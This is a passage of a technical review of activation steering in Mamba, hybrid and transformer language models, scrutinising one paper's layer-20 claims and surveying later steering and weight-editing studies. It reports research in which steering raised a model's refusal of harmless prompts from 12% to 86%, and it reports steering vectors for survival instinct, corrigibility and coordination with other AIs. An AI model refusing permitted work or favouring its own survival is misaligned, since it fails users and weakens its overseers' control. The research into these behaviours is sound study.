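Mamba-130m scored 100% accuracy on LongBench v2 with and without steering, so the benchmark can't show a gain or a loss in accuracy. The average across its five measures still rose from 83.8% to 87.3%, mostly because "confidence" went from 22.0% to 36.6%, which isn't an improvement by itself.

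In Pathfinder, a task from Long Range Arena, a model must decide whether a path connects two dots in an image. Guessing should be right about half the time. In this study GPT-2 scored 100% and Mamba-2 scored 1%, which suggests that the test measured something other than path-tracing ability, perhaps a preference for one answer. Mamba-130m's rise from 60% to 74% with steering is therefore hard to interpret.

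Steering also lowered perplexity from 36.8 to 28.8, which would be a surprisingly large improvement compared with the 1.5-point gain in accuracy on the Pile. The share of active features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, rose from 19% to 60%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was using more of its capacity. But the paper counts a feature as active if its value exceeds 0.1, and making activations several times larger can push features over a fixed threshold without adding any information.

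The paper says it remains unclear whether the method would work for other architectures, particularly at very large sizes, or for tasks such as large-scale reasoning.

### Removing the layer also raised accuracy

Mohan and colleagues tested the importance of layer 20 by removing its activations and those of nearby layers. They also removed groups of coordinates within layer 20.

| What they removed | Next-token accuracy |
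|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% |
| Layer 18 | 56.5% |
| Layer 19 | 33.0% |
| Layer 20 | 77.0% |
| Layer 21 | 32.0% |
| Layer 22 | 8.0% |
| Delta-sensitive coordinates of layer 20 | 78.0% |
| Random coordinates of layer 20 | 50.0% |
| High-variance coordinates of layer 20 | 42.0% |

By these figures, switching off layer 20 helps the model far more than amplifying it does. The authors argue that both can help because the layer concentrates information too much. That's possible in principle, since a model could work better with a signal that is either absent or very strong than with one in between.

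The paper's own search makes this hard to believe. Multiplying the coordinates by 0.1 nearly removes them, yet it lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 37.0%. For all the results to hold, accuracy would have to drop by 10 points as the signal shrinks to a tenth, then rise far above its original level as the last tenth disappears. The search and the ablations also start from different baselines, 47.0% and 63.5%, even though both used the Pile. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

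The single-coordinate tests add another conflict. Removing any one of 435 coordinates lowered accuracy by more than 2%, but removing all the Delta-sensitive coordinates, including those 435, apparently raised it by 14.5 points. Interactions between coordinates could produce this reversal only if they were very strong. It is also puzzling that removing random coordinates lowered accuracy to 50%. The paper doesn't give the size of the random group, but if it was as large as the Delta-sensitive group, about 87% of its coordinates would also be Delta-sensitive.

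There is also reason to doubt the improvement itself. Mamba-130m was trained to predict the next token on the Pile. If removing layer 20 raised its accuracy on the Pile by 13.5 points, training missed a large gain that only required shrinking one output matrix. A measurement error seems more likely than a trained layer that does this much harm.

### The bias as a master gate

The KL divergence of 813 is the most striking evidence for the importance of `dt_proj.bias`, but it is too large to be an ordinary average over next-token predictions if ablation only made them less informative. Mamba's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if ablation left the model guessing uniformly, the KL divergence from the original would be at most log(50,000), or about 10.8. An average of 813 would require the ablated model to assign probabilities around e⁻⁸¹³ to tokens the original model expected, even though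 55% of its top predictions stayed the same. The figure might be a total over many tokens, or a ratio to some baseline, which would fit the neighbouring layers' values of exactly 1.0.

It's also unclear what was ablated. The paper reports 813 and a gradient size of 0.072 both for layer 20 and for its `dt_proj.bias`. If both numbers describe the whole layer, they aren't evidence about the bias in particular. And if removing the layer damages the predictions so severely, it shouldn't raise their accuracy to 77%.

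Ablating a bias is a poor test of a gate. At the start of training, the bias puts step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, so its entries lie between about −6.9 and −2.3. Setting an entry to zero raises the baseline step size to softplus(0), or about 0.69, rather than switching it off. A state entry with A = −1 would then lose half its content at every token, and entries that decay faster would lose nearly everything. A large effect would show that the model can't work with such a short memory in that layer, but not that smaller changes to the bias give useful control.

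The comparison with other layers is less clear than the summary suggests. At three checkpoints, the attribution score for layer 20's bias was 1.7 to 2.1 times that for layer 19's, whereas the summary table gives a ratio of 5.

The decomposition methods don't directly support singling out a bias. Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues both leave biases undecomposed and treat each one as a component that is active on every input. They note that one could fold a bias into its weight matrix as an extra column, but Mohan and colleagues don't report doing this. If Mohan and colleagues also left biases undecomposed, the bias could appear stable across inputs partly because the method treats it as always active.

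Their description of the gate also differs from Mamba's equations. They write that lowering the bias opens the gate and lets more information through, while raising it closes the gate. But raising the bias increases the step size, which makes the layer write new input more strongly and forget old information faster. The bias therefore sets the balance between new and old information, separately for each of the layer's 1,536 channels. Calling it a gate has some basis, since the simplest version of Mamba's update is a sigmoid gate, but a sigmoid changes gradually rather than switching at a threshold.

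Mohan and colleagues make a larger error when they list as a limitation of Mamba that its step size, Δ, is the same everywhere and fixed after training, so the model can't adjust its timescale to the input. Only the bias is fixed. A formula in their own paper shows that the model adds this bias to a value computed from the current token, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso index Δ by both token and channel. Editing the bias shifts the baseline of Δ but doesn't add the ability to adapt to the input, which the model already has.

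The meaning of the entropy spike is uncertain too. Mohan and colleagues chose layer 20 because it had the highest entropy, but on their slides they equate high entropy with diverse information flow and low entropy with a bottleneck. By that rule, layers 22 and 23 would be the bottleneck. Layer 20's high effective rank also suggests that its representations use more dimensions than its neighbours', which is the opposite of a bottleneck.

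### Stable-Mamba as a test of the bottleneck

Stable-Mamba changes seven things, so retraining with the new architecture does not provide independent evidence for the supposed cause. It runs three recurrent updates in parallel, with initial decay values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, and combines their outputs with learned weights. It also adds sparse attention around the bottleneck, several learned gates, a component that varies how strongly the model compresses its activations, and new scaling for the gradients and residual connections.

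Any of these could have improved the results. Parallel updates with different memory spans might have helped even if layer 20 had never been a problem, and attention gives the model another way to retrieve earlier text. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test the changes separately.

The paper describes the redesign as adding only 256 parameters, but its cost table lists 1.77 million parameters per layer each for the three recurrent updates and for the gates. The comparison may therefore be between models of quite different sizes. The largest gain, from 60% to 95%, was on Pathfinder, the test with the implausible scores for other models.

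### Can the modules be changed separately?

The near-zero interaction between the five modules is the main evidence for control without disruption. If two modules don't interact, the effect of changing both is the sum of the effects of changing each alone. One could then adjust the temporal gate without affecting how the state-space core responds to other edits.

In Mamba, the effects of editing different modules generally do not add up. `dt_proj.bias` of layer 20 is in the temporal gate module and `A_log` of the same layer is in the state-space core, but the update multiplies the quantities they produce in exp(ΔA). For example, a state entry with A = −1 and step sizes of 0.1 keeps 13.5% of an item after 20 tokens. Doubling either A or the step size leaves 1.8%, a loss of 11.7 points. Doubling both leaves 0.03%, whereas adding the two losses would give an impossible −9.9%.

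The measured interaction could still be close to zero if Mohan and colleagues made very small changes. The effects of small enough changes to almost any two parameters in a neural network simply add together, even when large changes would interact strongly. They don't report the size of the changes or the interaction values, so the result can't support multiplying activations by 5.

Another weakness is that the modules' mean effects range only from −41.35 to −41.54, a difference of less than 0.5%. The paper credits the temporal gate with disproportionate control, but its mean effect is almost the same as that of the token embeddings and assorted biases. Since the mean effect barely depends on which parameters one changes, it may consist mostly of a constant unrelated to them. The modules differ mainly in how much their effects vary, and a module's consistent effect isn't necessarily separate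 from the effects of other modules. Each module also contains whole weight tensors that the model uses on every text, unlike the rarely used components that parameter decomposition looks for.

The study includes some evidence against separability. It identified the coordinates associated with different facts and measured the overlap between pairs of facts, dividing the number of shared coordinates by the number that either fact used. At layer 21, the overlap was 0.897 both for facts about the same relation and for facts about different relations, so the coordinates at this layer don't distinguish one kind of fact from another. Layer 20 isn't in the table, but the overlaps were even higher in the earlier layers tested.

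But this test has little power. The reported numbers imply that each fact used about 720 of the 768 coordinates, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.88. Facts about the same relation overlapped noticeably more only in the last layer, at 0.717 against 0.648. In GPT-2's last layer, the figures were 0.381 and 0.231.

Facts can also share coordinates and still be separable. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two coordinates but are perpendicular, so a rank-one edit can change one without affecting the other, but multiplying the first coordinate by 5 changes both. High overlap is therefore a more serious problem for this kind of steering than for editing facts in a projection matrix.

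An ablation of Delta-sensitive coordinates supports the same conclusion. It increased Mamba's perplexity on all nine types of fact tested, by between 46% (continents) and 475% (capitals). The paper quotes an increase of 394.1%, but that is the result for one relation, the original network of a television programme, and the average over the nine is about 198%. In GPT-2, the corresponding ablation lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. If the Mamba result is right, many kinds of facts depend on the coordinates that the steering procedure selects, so amplifying those coordinates could affect all of those facts at once.

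The paper omits most of the tests needed to show that the edit is free of unwanted side effects. It doesn't report how many correct answers became wrong after steering, or the KL divergence between the steered and original models on unrelated text. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, but its average score can rise even if the model gets some facts wrong that it used to get right. The impact statement calls for further evaluation, in case steering amplifies biased or fraudulent behaviour.

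## Editing activations and recurrent states in state-space models

Mohan and colleagues amplified layer 20 by multiplying most of the block's output by fixed constants. A more selective approach is to shift the residual stream or the recurrent state along a direction that represents a behaviour or a word.

### Steering vectors in Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5 on chat data, then tried contrastive activation addition, a steering method developed for transformers, on both models.

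The method uses pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question but end with different answer letters, only one of which shows a certain behaviour. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector is the average residual-stream activation at the letters that show the behaviour, minus the average at the letters that don't. It is usually applied with a strength between −3 and 3.

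Paulo and colleagues tested seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. In Mamba, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same dataset, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed.

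Even these modest figures may be too high. For each positive strength, the researchers reported the result from the layer where the behaviour was most probable, and for each negative strength, from the layer where it was least probable. Choosing layers this way would also make a vector that only added noise seem to work, and the researchers didn't compare their vectors with random ones.

Applying the same subtraction to recurrent states gives a state vector. Steering through the state worked in both models. Steering the residual stream and the state together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering only one, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. This is unsurprising, because changing the residual stream already alters what later blocks write into their states.

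A single edit to the state can also affect the tokens that follow. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a state vector once, at the last token before the reply. A vector made by subtracting "Write in English" from "Use French" produced a French story about a dog named Harry. A vector for the style of a text message, at strength 1, produced a cheerful message about new AirPods with a dog hashtag. At strength 2, the whole reply was "U ok?", which has the style but no story. These are selected examples, and the paper includes no test of the steered models on unrelated text.

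In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) steered Falcon-Mamba-7B towards refusal on every prompt. As a side effect, its refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 12% to 86%.

### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid derive a direction for each word from the model's derivatives instead of from pairs of examples. They use the Jacobian lens and extend it to recurrent states. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

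The lens estimates how a small change to an activation affects the model's output at that token and later ones. Let h be the residual vector at some block and token, and let Z be the sum of the final block's residual vectors over the text. The lens for that block is the average derivative

J = E[∂Z/∂h]

taken over many tokens and texts. Wang and Reid used 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each cut to 128 tokens.

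To read an activation h, one computes Jh and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the model is poised to produce. The direction for editing in a word w is Jᵀ W_U[w], where W_U[w] is the row of W_U for that word. Ignoring the final normalisation, moving h in this direction raises the word's estimated score faster than moving it in any other.

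Suppose h has two numbers, the rows of J are (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the score for "Brazil" is the first number of Jh. The direction for "Brazil" is (1, 2). Adding (1, 2) to h raises the score by 5, while a step of the same length along the first coordinate raises it by about 2.2.

The state lens replaces h with the recurrent state. A state entry affects the output through the current readout and through whatever survives to later tokens, so the total effect g_t follows a backward recurrence:

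g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} Ā_{t+1}

Here r_t is the effect through the current readout and Ā is the decay factor. If every readout has the same effect r, an entry that keeps 90.5% of its content per token has a total effect of up to 10.5r, while one that keeps 13.5% has a total effect of at most 1.16r. This full version of the lens therefore gives more weight to entries that fade slowly. Wang and Reid also tested a version that uses only r_t.

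The state lens recovers concepts that the residual lens misses. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid tracked the unstated concept "Seattle" in a question about the northern border of the state where the Space Needle stands. At block 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every block at the words "its northern border", then returned. Over a set of such multi-step questions, recovery of the unstated concept scored 0.557 from the state, 0.475 from the residual stream and 0.679 from both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

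But the model's answers may not depend on a direction that reveals a concept. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from Mamba-2's state throughout the middle half of its blocks, all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The same ablation in the residual stream left 22 of the 37 correct, but removing plain coordinates with similar variance left 22 or 26 correct.

### Coordinate exchange and sign-guarded steering

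Suppose we want the model to treat "Canada" as "Brazil". Let a and b be the lens directions for the two words, each scaled to length 1, and let x be the activation. Coordinate exchange, which comes from the original transformer work, finds how much of a and b the activation contains and swaps the two amounts:

x′ = x + V(P − I)V⁺x

V has a and b as its columns, its pseudoinverse V⁺ extracts the two amounts, and P swaps them. With directions of length 1, this simplifies to

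x′ = x − 2d (d·x)/(d·d), where d = b − a

This reverses the part of x that lies along d. If the activation already leans towards Brazil, exchange pushes it back towards Canada.

Wang and Reid's sign-guarded steering always pushes from source to target:

x′ = x + |a·x| (b − a)

An older rule, signed transfer, is the same but without the absolute value. The table shows all three rules applied to activations with two coordinates, the first for Canada and the second for Brazil.

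| Activation | Exchange | Signed transfer | Sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (0, −1) | (−4, 3) |

Only sign-guarded steering raises the Brazil coordinate every time. The edits also differ in size. In the first row, exchange moves the activation by 2.8 and sign-guarded steering by 4.2.

The guarantee covers only a single activation, but in the experiments the edits acted at every prompt token and at many blocks in the middle half of the model. Their effects could therefore accumulate, and later blocks could amplify or undo them.

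### Naming the edited word

In the simplest test, the model has to name a member of a category, such as a country. The target is a word outside the unedited model's top ten predictions for the next token, and an edit succeeds if it moves the target into the top five.

| Model | Trials | Exchange, both places | Signed transfer, both | Sign-guarded, both | Exchange, state only | Sign-guarded, state only |
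|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 85 | 446 | 426 | 31 | 290 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 114 | 47 | 333 | 1 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 207 | 703 | 677 | 7 | 662 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 621 | 130 | 583 | 621 | 0 | 489 |

Sign-guarded steering does far better than exchange everywhere, but the older signed transfer succeeded on every Mamba-1 trial and on 703 of 728 Mamba-3 trials. In those models, the guard slightly lowered the score for joint edits. It made a large difference in Mamba-2 and in edits to the state alone. For state-only edits, signed transfer succeeded on only 32, 0, 115 and 7 trials in the four models.

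The direction of the edit matters. Edits in random directions, matched in size to the joint sign-guarded edits, succeeded on at most 7 of 446 trials in Mamba-1, 4 of 335 in Mamba-2 and none in Mamba-3 or Nemotron. Reversing the sign-guarded edit to Mamba-2's state produced no successes and worsened the target's rank on all 335 trials.

However, the exchange and sign-guarded edits differed in size, so some of the sign-guarded method's advantage could come from larger edits. When Wang and Reid fixed the edit to Mamba-2's state at a small relative size at each site, successes fell from 258 to 49. The target word still moved up the ranking on 332 of 335 trials, but getting it into the top five usually took a larger edit.

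How easily an inserted word reaches the output also depends on the model. In another test, a word's direction was added to the state at eight times the usual activation size, and the model was then given the beginning of a reply in which it reports an injected thought. Nemotron named the word on 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 on 49 of 101, Mamba-2 on 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 on none.

### When the edited word displaces the answer

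A harder test requires the model to use the edited concept. For example, if an edit changes Einstein to Newton in a question about a physicist's first name, the right answer becomes "Isaac". But with sign-guarded edits in both places, all three Mamba models and Nemotron answered "Newton".

This happened often. The table shows results on 90 two-hop questions, where the model must first identify something and then recall a fact about it.

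| | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question answered correctly before editing | 20 | 25 | 27 | 49 |
| Requested new answer: exchange, both places | 6 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Requested new answer: sign-guarded, both places | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Requested new answer: sign-guarded, state only | 1 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Edited concept given instead: sign-guarded, both places | 55 | 37 | 74 | 73 |
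| Edited concept given instead: sign-guarded, state only | 0 | 10 | 14 | 31 |

On Mamba-3, the sign-guarded edit to the state alone produced the requested answer on 16 of 90 questions, one of which already met the criterion without any edit. The random controls scored 1 each. Editing the residual stream as well reduced the total to zero, and on 11 of the 16 questions the model answered with the substituted concept itself. For example, when the edit changed an elephant to a snake in a question about the animal's nose, the model answered "tongue", as requested, after the state-only edit and "snake" after the joint edit.

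The residual edit seems to override the state edit here. The residual edit alone also scored zero, with 63 answers that just named the edited concept. But editing both places isn't always harmful. Signed transfer scored 12 in Mamba-3's state, 3 in its residual stream and 14 in both.

Wang and Reid don't identify the mechanism, but the way the lens works suggests a possible explanation. The direction for "Newton" is the one that most increases the model's tendency to output "Newton". A strong push along it may change which physicist the model represents, but it also makes the name itself more likely, and the name then competes with "Isaac". The naming test can't detect this side effect because the promoted word is the right answer in that test.

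Exchange tends to fail differently. When it didn't produce the requested answer, the model's first token was usually the same as before the edit. In Mamba-3, 13 of the 27 originally correct answers survived, but these were failed edits rather than evidence of good preservation.

The low scores partly reflect weak models. Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and Wang and Reid didn't check whether it could answer the substituted questions when asked directly.

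They also didn't test the edits on unrelated text, so there are no perplexity or KL divergence measurements of side effects. Their ablations suggest that a steering vector could disturb much more than its intended target if it happened to alter an unusually large coordinate of the residual stream. One such coordinate in Mamba-2 is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate, and removing it throughout the middle blocks left none of 37 correct answers intact. Removing a similar coordinate in Mamba-3 left none of 32 intact, while removing the largest coordinate in Mamba-1 left 22 of 27.

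### What the state controls in hybrid models

In a hybrid model, attention has its own memory, which may limit what a state edit can do. In Nemotron, signed transfer produced the requested answer on 31 of 90 two-hop questions when applied to the residual stream, on none when applied to the state, and on 31 when applied to both. But the comparison favours the residual stream, because Wang and Reid edited the residual stream at 27 blocks and the state at only 12.

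Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory more directly. After a model had processed a context, they erased either the attention cache (the stored keys and values) or the recurrent state, kept the other, and asked a question. The table shows the percentage of correct responses or, for personas, the percentage in the right style.

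| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a small dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

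Exact lookup depended on attention, while language and persona depended mostly on the state. With only the cache, a model could often name the language it was supposed to use and still reply in English. The split was weaker in the larger Falcon models. In the 34-billion-parameter version, persona survived better in the cache (33%) than in the state (18%).

Erasing one memory puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, every answer used the value from the cache's context and the language from the state's context. In Falcon-H1-7B, this happened in 87–89% of trials, and all the failures involved the language.

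Replacing the whole state switched the language without harming lookup, which is some of the better evidence that a state edit can change one behaviour and leave another alone. The edit may still have had other effects. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly reported that "sleep" had been in a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. The state evidently keeps the gist of a text, so a state taken from another context might also bring in that context's topics.

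The lookup result also contrasts with *The Key Handoff*, in which replacing the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer shifted answers towards a location stored there. Afendulev and colleagues replaced the state in every recurrent layer, but they did so before the model read the question. This may explain the difference, because information that attention retrieved afterwards could still pass through those late layers.

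Anyone repeating these experiments should first check that the model uses the edited state, because an edit it ignores would appear to have no side effects. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations of hybrid layers silently ignore a restored state when processing several tokens at once. In one model, restoring the state had exactly zero effect on the output until the researchers fed in the question one token at a time.

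### Steering what a hybrid writes to its state

Software can also control which parts of a prompt enter the state. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, used this to make models rely less on a user's unsupported claims and more on a supplied passage. The model first quotes the claim and the relevant part of the passage in an extra call. The software then changes how strongly the model uses those tokens as it answers.

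In Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, each token has a write gate β between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly it changes the state. The method replaces it with

- αβ for tokens in the user's claim
- β + ρ(1 − β) for tokens in the passage

With the settings chosen for Qwen3.5-9B (α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5), a gate of 0.4 becomes 0.12 for the claim and 0.7 for the passage. In the attention layers, the software multiplies the claim's attention weights by 0.3 before rescaling, and raises the passage's share of attention.

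He et al. tested Qwen3.5-9B on 182 questions that it answered correctly without any added text. They then added false claims, passages supporting a different answer, or both. Steering cut the rate at which the model followed a false claim from 24.5% to 6.0%, and raised the rate at which it followed the passage from 50.5% to 60.2%. When they steered the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the model followed false claims more often than without steering (30.2%) and the passage less often (42.0%).

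They also checked for side effects on questions where the added text supported the right answer. Accuracy rose from 97.3% to 97.8% with a correct claim, a difference of one question, and from 94.0% to 97.8% with a supporting passage. Suppressing claims completely in the attention and recurrent layers further reduced how often the model followed false claims, to 1.9%, but lowered accuracy with correct claims to 92.9%.

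If the extra call finds neither a claim nor a relevant passage, the unmodified model produces the answer. This limits side effects on unrelated prompts, as long as the extra call doesn't select the wrong text. But following the passage isn't always desirable. The passages that contradicted the model's original answer were deliberately false, so a higher score also means that the model followed more false passages.

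The recurrent part of the method may contribute little. When He and colleagues set ρ to zero, so that the write gates no longer amplified the passage, the model followed a passage 59.3% of the time, down from 62.1%. When the prompt also contained a competing false claim, the model followed the passage 59.9% of the time without this amplification and 58.2% with it. They used the same α in both kinds of layer, so these results don't show how much of the resistance to false claims came from the recurrent state.

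## Parameter edits compared with activation steering in transformers

Most steering methods used in Mamba come from work on transformers. Researchers have also measured side effects most thoroughly in transformers, and have compared steering with weight changes on the same tasks in these models. These results help predict how the two approaches would compare in Mamba, except where a difference comes from the architecture.

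### Making and applying a steering vector

Activation steering in transformers began with single pairs of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, then adds the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text. The paper contrasts this method with fine-tuning and weight editing, which have known side effects on overall performance.

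Later methods average over many examples. For their benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 72 responses that mentioned a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 72 ordinary responses. The simplest vector in their comparison, v, is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add such a vector at every token of the prompt and the reply:

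h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here α is the strength and n̄ adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. If n̄ is 60 and α is 0.1, every token's residual vector moves by 6 in the direction v. All later layers then work on the changed vectors.

Activation steering also requires choosing a layer. Ong and colleagues found the range of layers where steering reliably changed behaviour, then picked one near the middle, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. It takes less compute to pick the layer where the two sets of activations are furthest apart relative to their spread, but a direction that separates two kinds of text well may be poor for steering. In AxBench, a linear probe (a classifier trained on the activations) scored 0.940 at detecting concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its direction scored only 0.098 out of 2 as a steering vector.

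The strength also needs tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best using five instructions, and reported its score on five others. With every method, replies followed the instruction less well as strength rose. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept itself also eventually became less prominent.

### How often steering works

Ong and colleagues made vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and refusal, and kept only those that significantly changed the target behaviour in the intended direction. In two Gemma 3 models, 52 vectors passed, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 47 did, leaving 22% and 30% of the behaviours, respectively, without a working vector.

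One likely reason is that averages include unrelated concepts and noise, and a few tokens dominate them (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026, *Steering by Influence*). For example, a vector for formal writing made from business letters might mostly represent the word "Dear". Dixon and colleagues instead weight each example by its estimated influence on the model's loss. Their vectors steered better than earlier ones on toxicity, truthfulness and mentions of particular objects, and largely preserved perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

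Training the vector can make an even larger difference. In one test in *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues steered two models on a personality classification task where the unsteered models scored 50%. Steering with the difference of averages raised the scores to only 53% and 55%, while trained vectors raised them to between 88% and 99%.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

To measure side effects, Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at five strengths and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength. They limited the strengths to a range that didn't produce garbled text. Another language model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to see how each rating changed with strength.

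Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The number of side effects also varied a lot with the behaviour being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

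Some of these effects are unsurprising. A vector for conciseness ought to make explanations shallower, and a single pattern, from terse to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation. But roughly half of the significant effects changed little when the researchers removed this pattern. The exact counts also depend on the judge. A second model's ratings agreed closely with the judge's, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours they checked.

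The side effects also weren't symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. A common safety check measures how similar two steering vectors are, but similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Vectors with low similarity to the refusal direction weren't reliably safer for refusal either.

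Ong and colleagues had more success predicting how a vector would change by the time it reached a later layer, using only text from the unsteered model. For the largest predicted side effects, this method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

### Weight changes and steering on the same task

Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

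| Method | What changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained low-rank edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | All weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weight matrices, through low-rank additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by adding a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, by adding an averaged vector | 0.239 |

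The paper concludes that steering lags far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but it counts LoReFT as fine-tuning even though LoReFT edits activations and leaves the model's weights alone. By the usual definition, LoReFT is a form of activation steering, and it is the best method after prompting. Training matters more than whether a method edits weights or activations. At layer 10 of the smaller model, a trained vector scored 0.633 and LoRA scored 0.637. A later reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), disputes the paper's separate conclusion that sparse autoencoders steer worse than simple baselines.

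Xu and colleagues compared the methods more closely. At one layer in each of two transformers, they trained a change to an MLP matrix, a LoRA update or a steering vector, using the same examples and training objectives. The table shows each method's scores on ten AxBench concepts. SPLIT, their own objective, rewards the target concept and is meant to preserve general competence.

| What they trained | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary objective | Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT | Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary objective | Qwen-2.5-7B, SPLIT |
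|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP matrix | 1.45 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Steering vector | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

The vector did about as well as the weight changes in Gemma and better than most of them in Qwen, although it has far fewer trainable parameters. With only ten concepts, small differences mean little. The scores can't be compared with those from AxBench, because Gemma-2-9B scored 0.50 here without any steering, more than the 0.32 that Wu and colleagues measured with an averaged vector at the same layer.

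Weight changes did much better in Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), *First-Order Steering*. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each of three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. To combine styles, they used weight arithmetic, adding the separate weight changes to the original matrix:

W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + s₃ΔW₃

They tested every combination on 100 prompts and used classifiers to check for each requested style. The combined adapters produced a requested style 78.2% of the time, compared with 27.4% for averaged steering vectors and 30.3% for the best existing steering method.

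That gap exaggerates the advantage of weight changes, because the adapters acted at every layer and the steering vectors at only one. A more informative test converted the adapters into steering vectors. An adapter with a small strength s changes an activation by roughly s times the derivative of that activation with respect to s. This derivative varies between prompts, so Kunda and colleagues averaged it across prompts to get one fixed vector per style. Averaging loses any effect specific to a prompt. If an adapter raises an activation by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the averaged vector does not change that activation.

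| Model | Adapters | Converted to vectors, all layers | Converted to a vector, one layer | Averaged vector, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 26.2% |

Steering at all layers kept most of the adapters' effect in Qwen but less than half in the other two models, so the number of layers can't explain the whole gap. The adapters probably also benefited from responding differently to different prompts. The gap was widest for analogies, which adapters produced 74.2% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the one-layer conversion and 2.1% for averaged vectors. This may be because a good analogy has to fit the question.

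In this study, weight changes generalised further than steering, since they worked in combinations that the researchers had not trained together. But the steering baselines used settings from earlier papers, which may not suit these models. The classifiers also checked only for style, so a garbled reply full of bullet points could count as a success.

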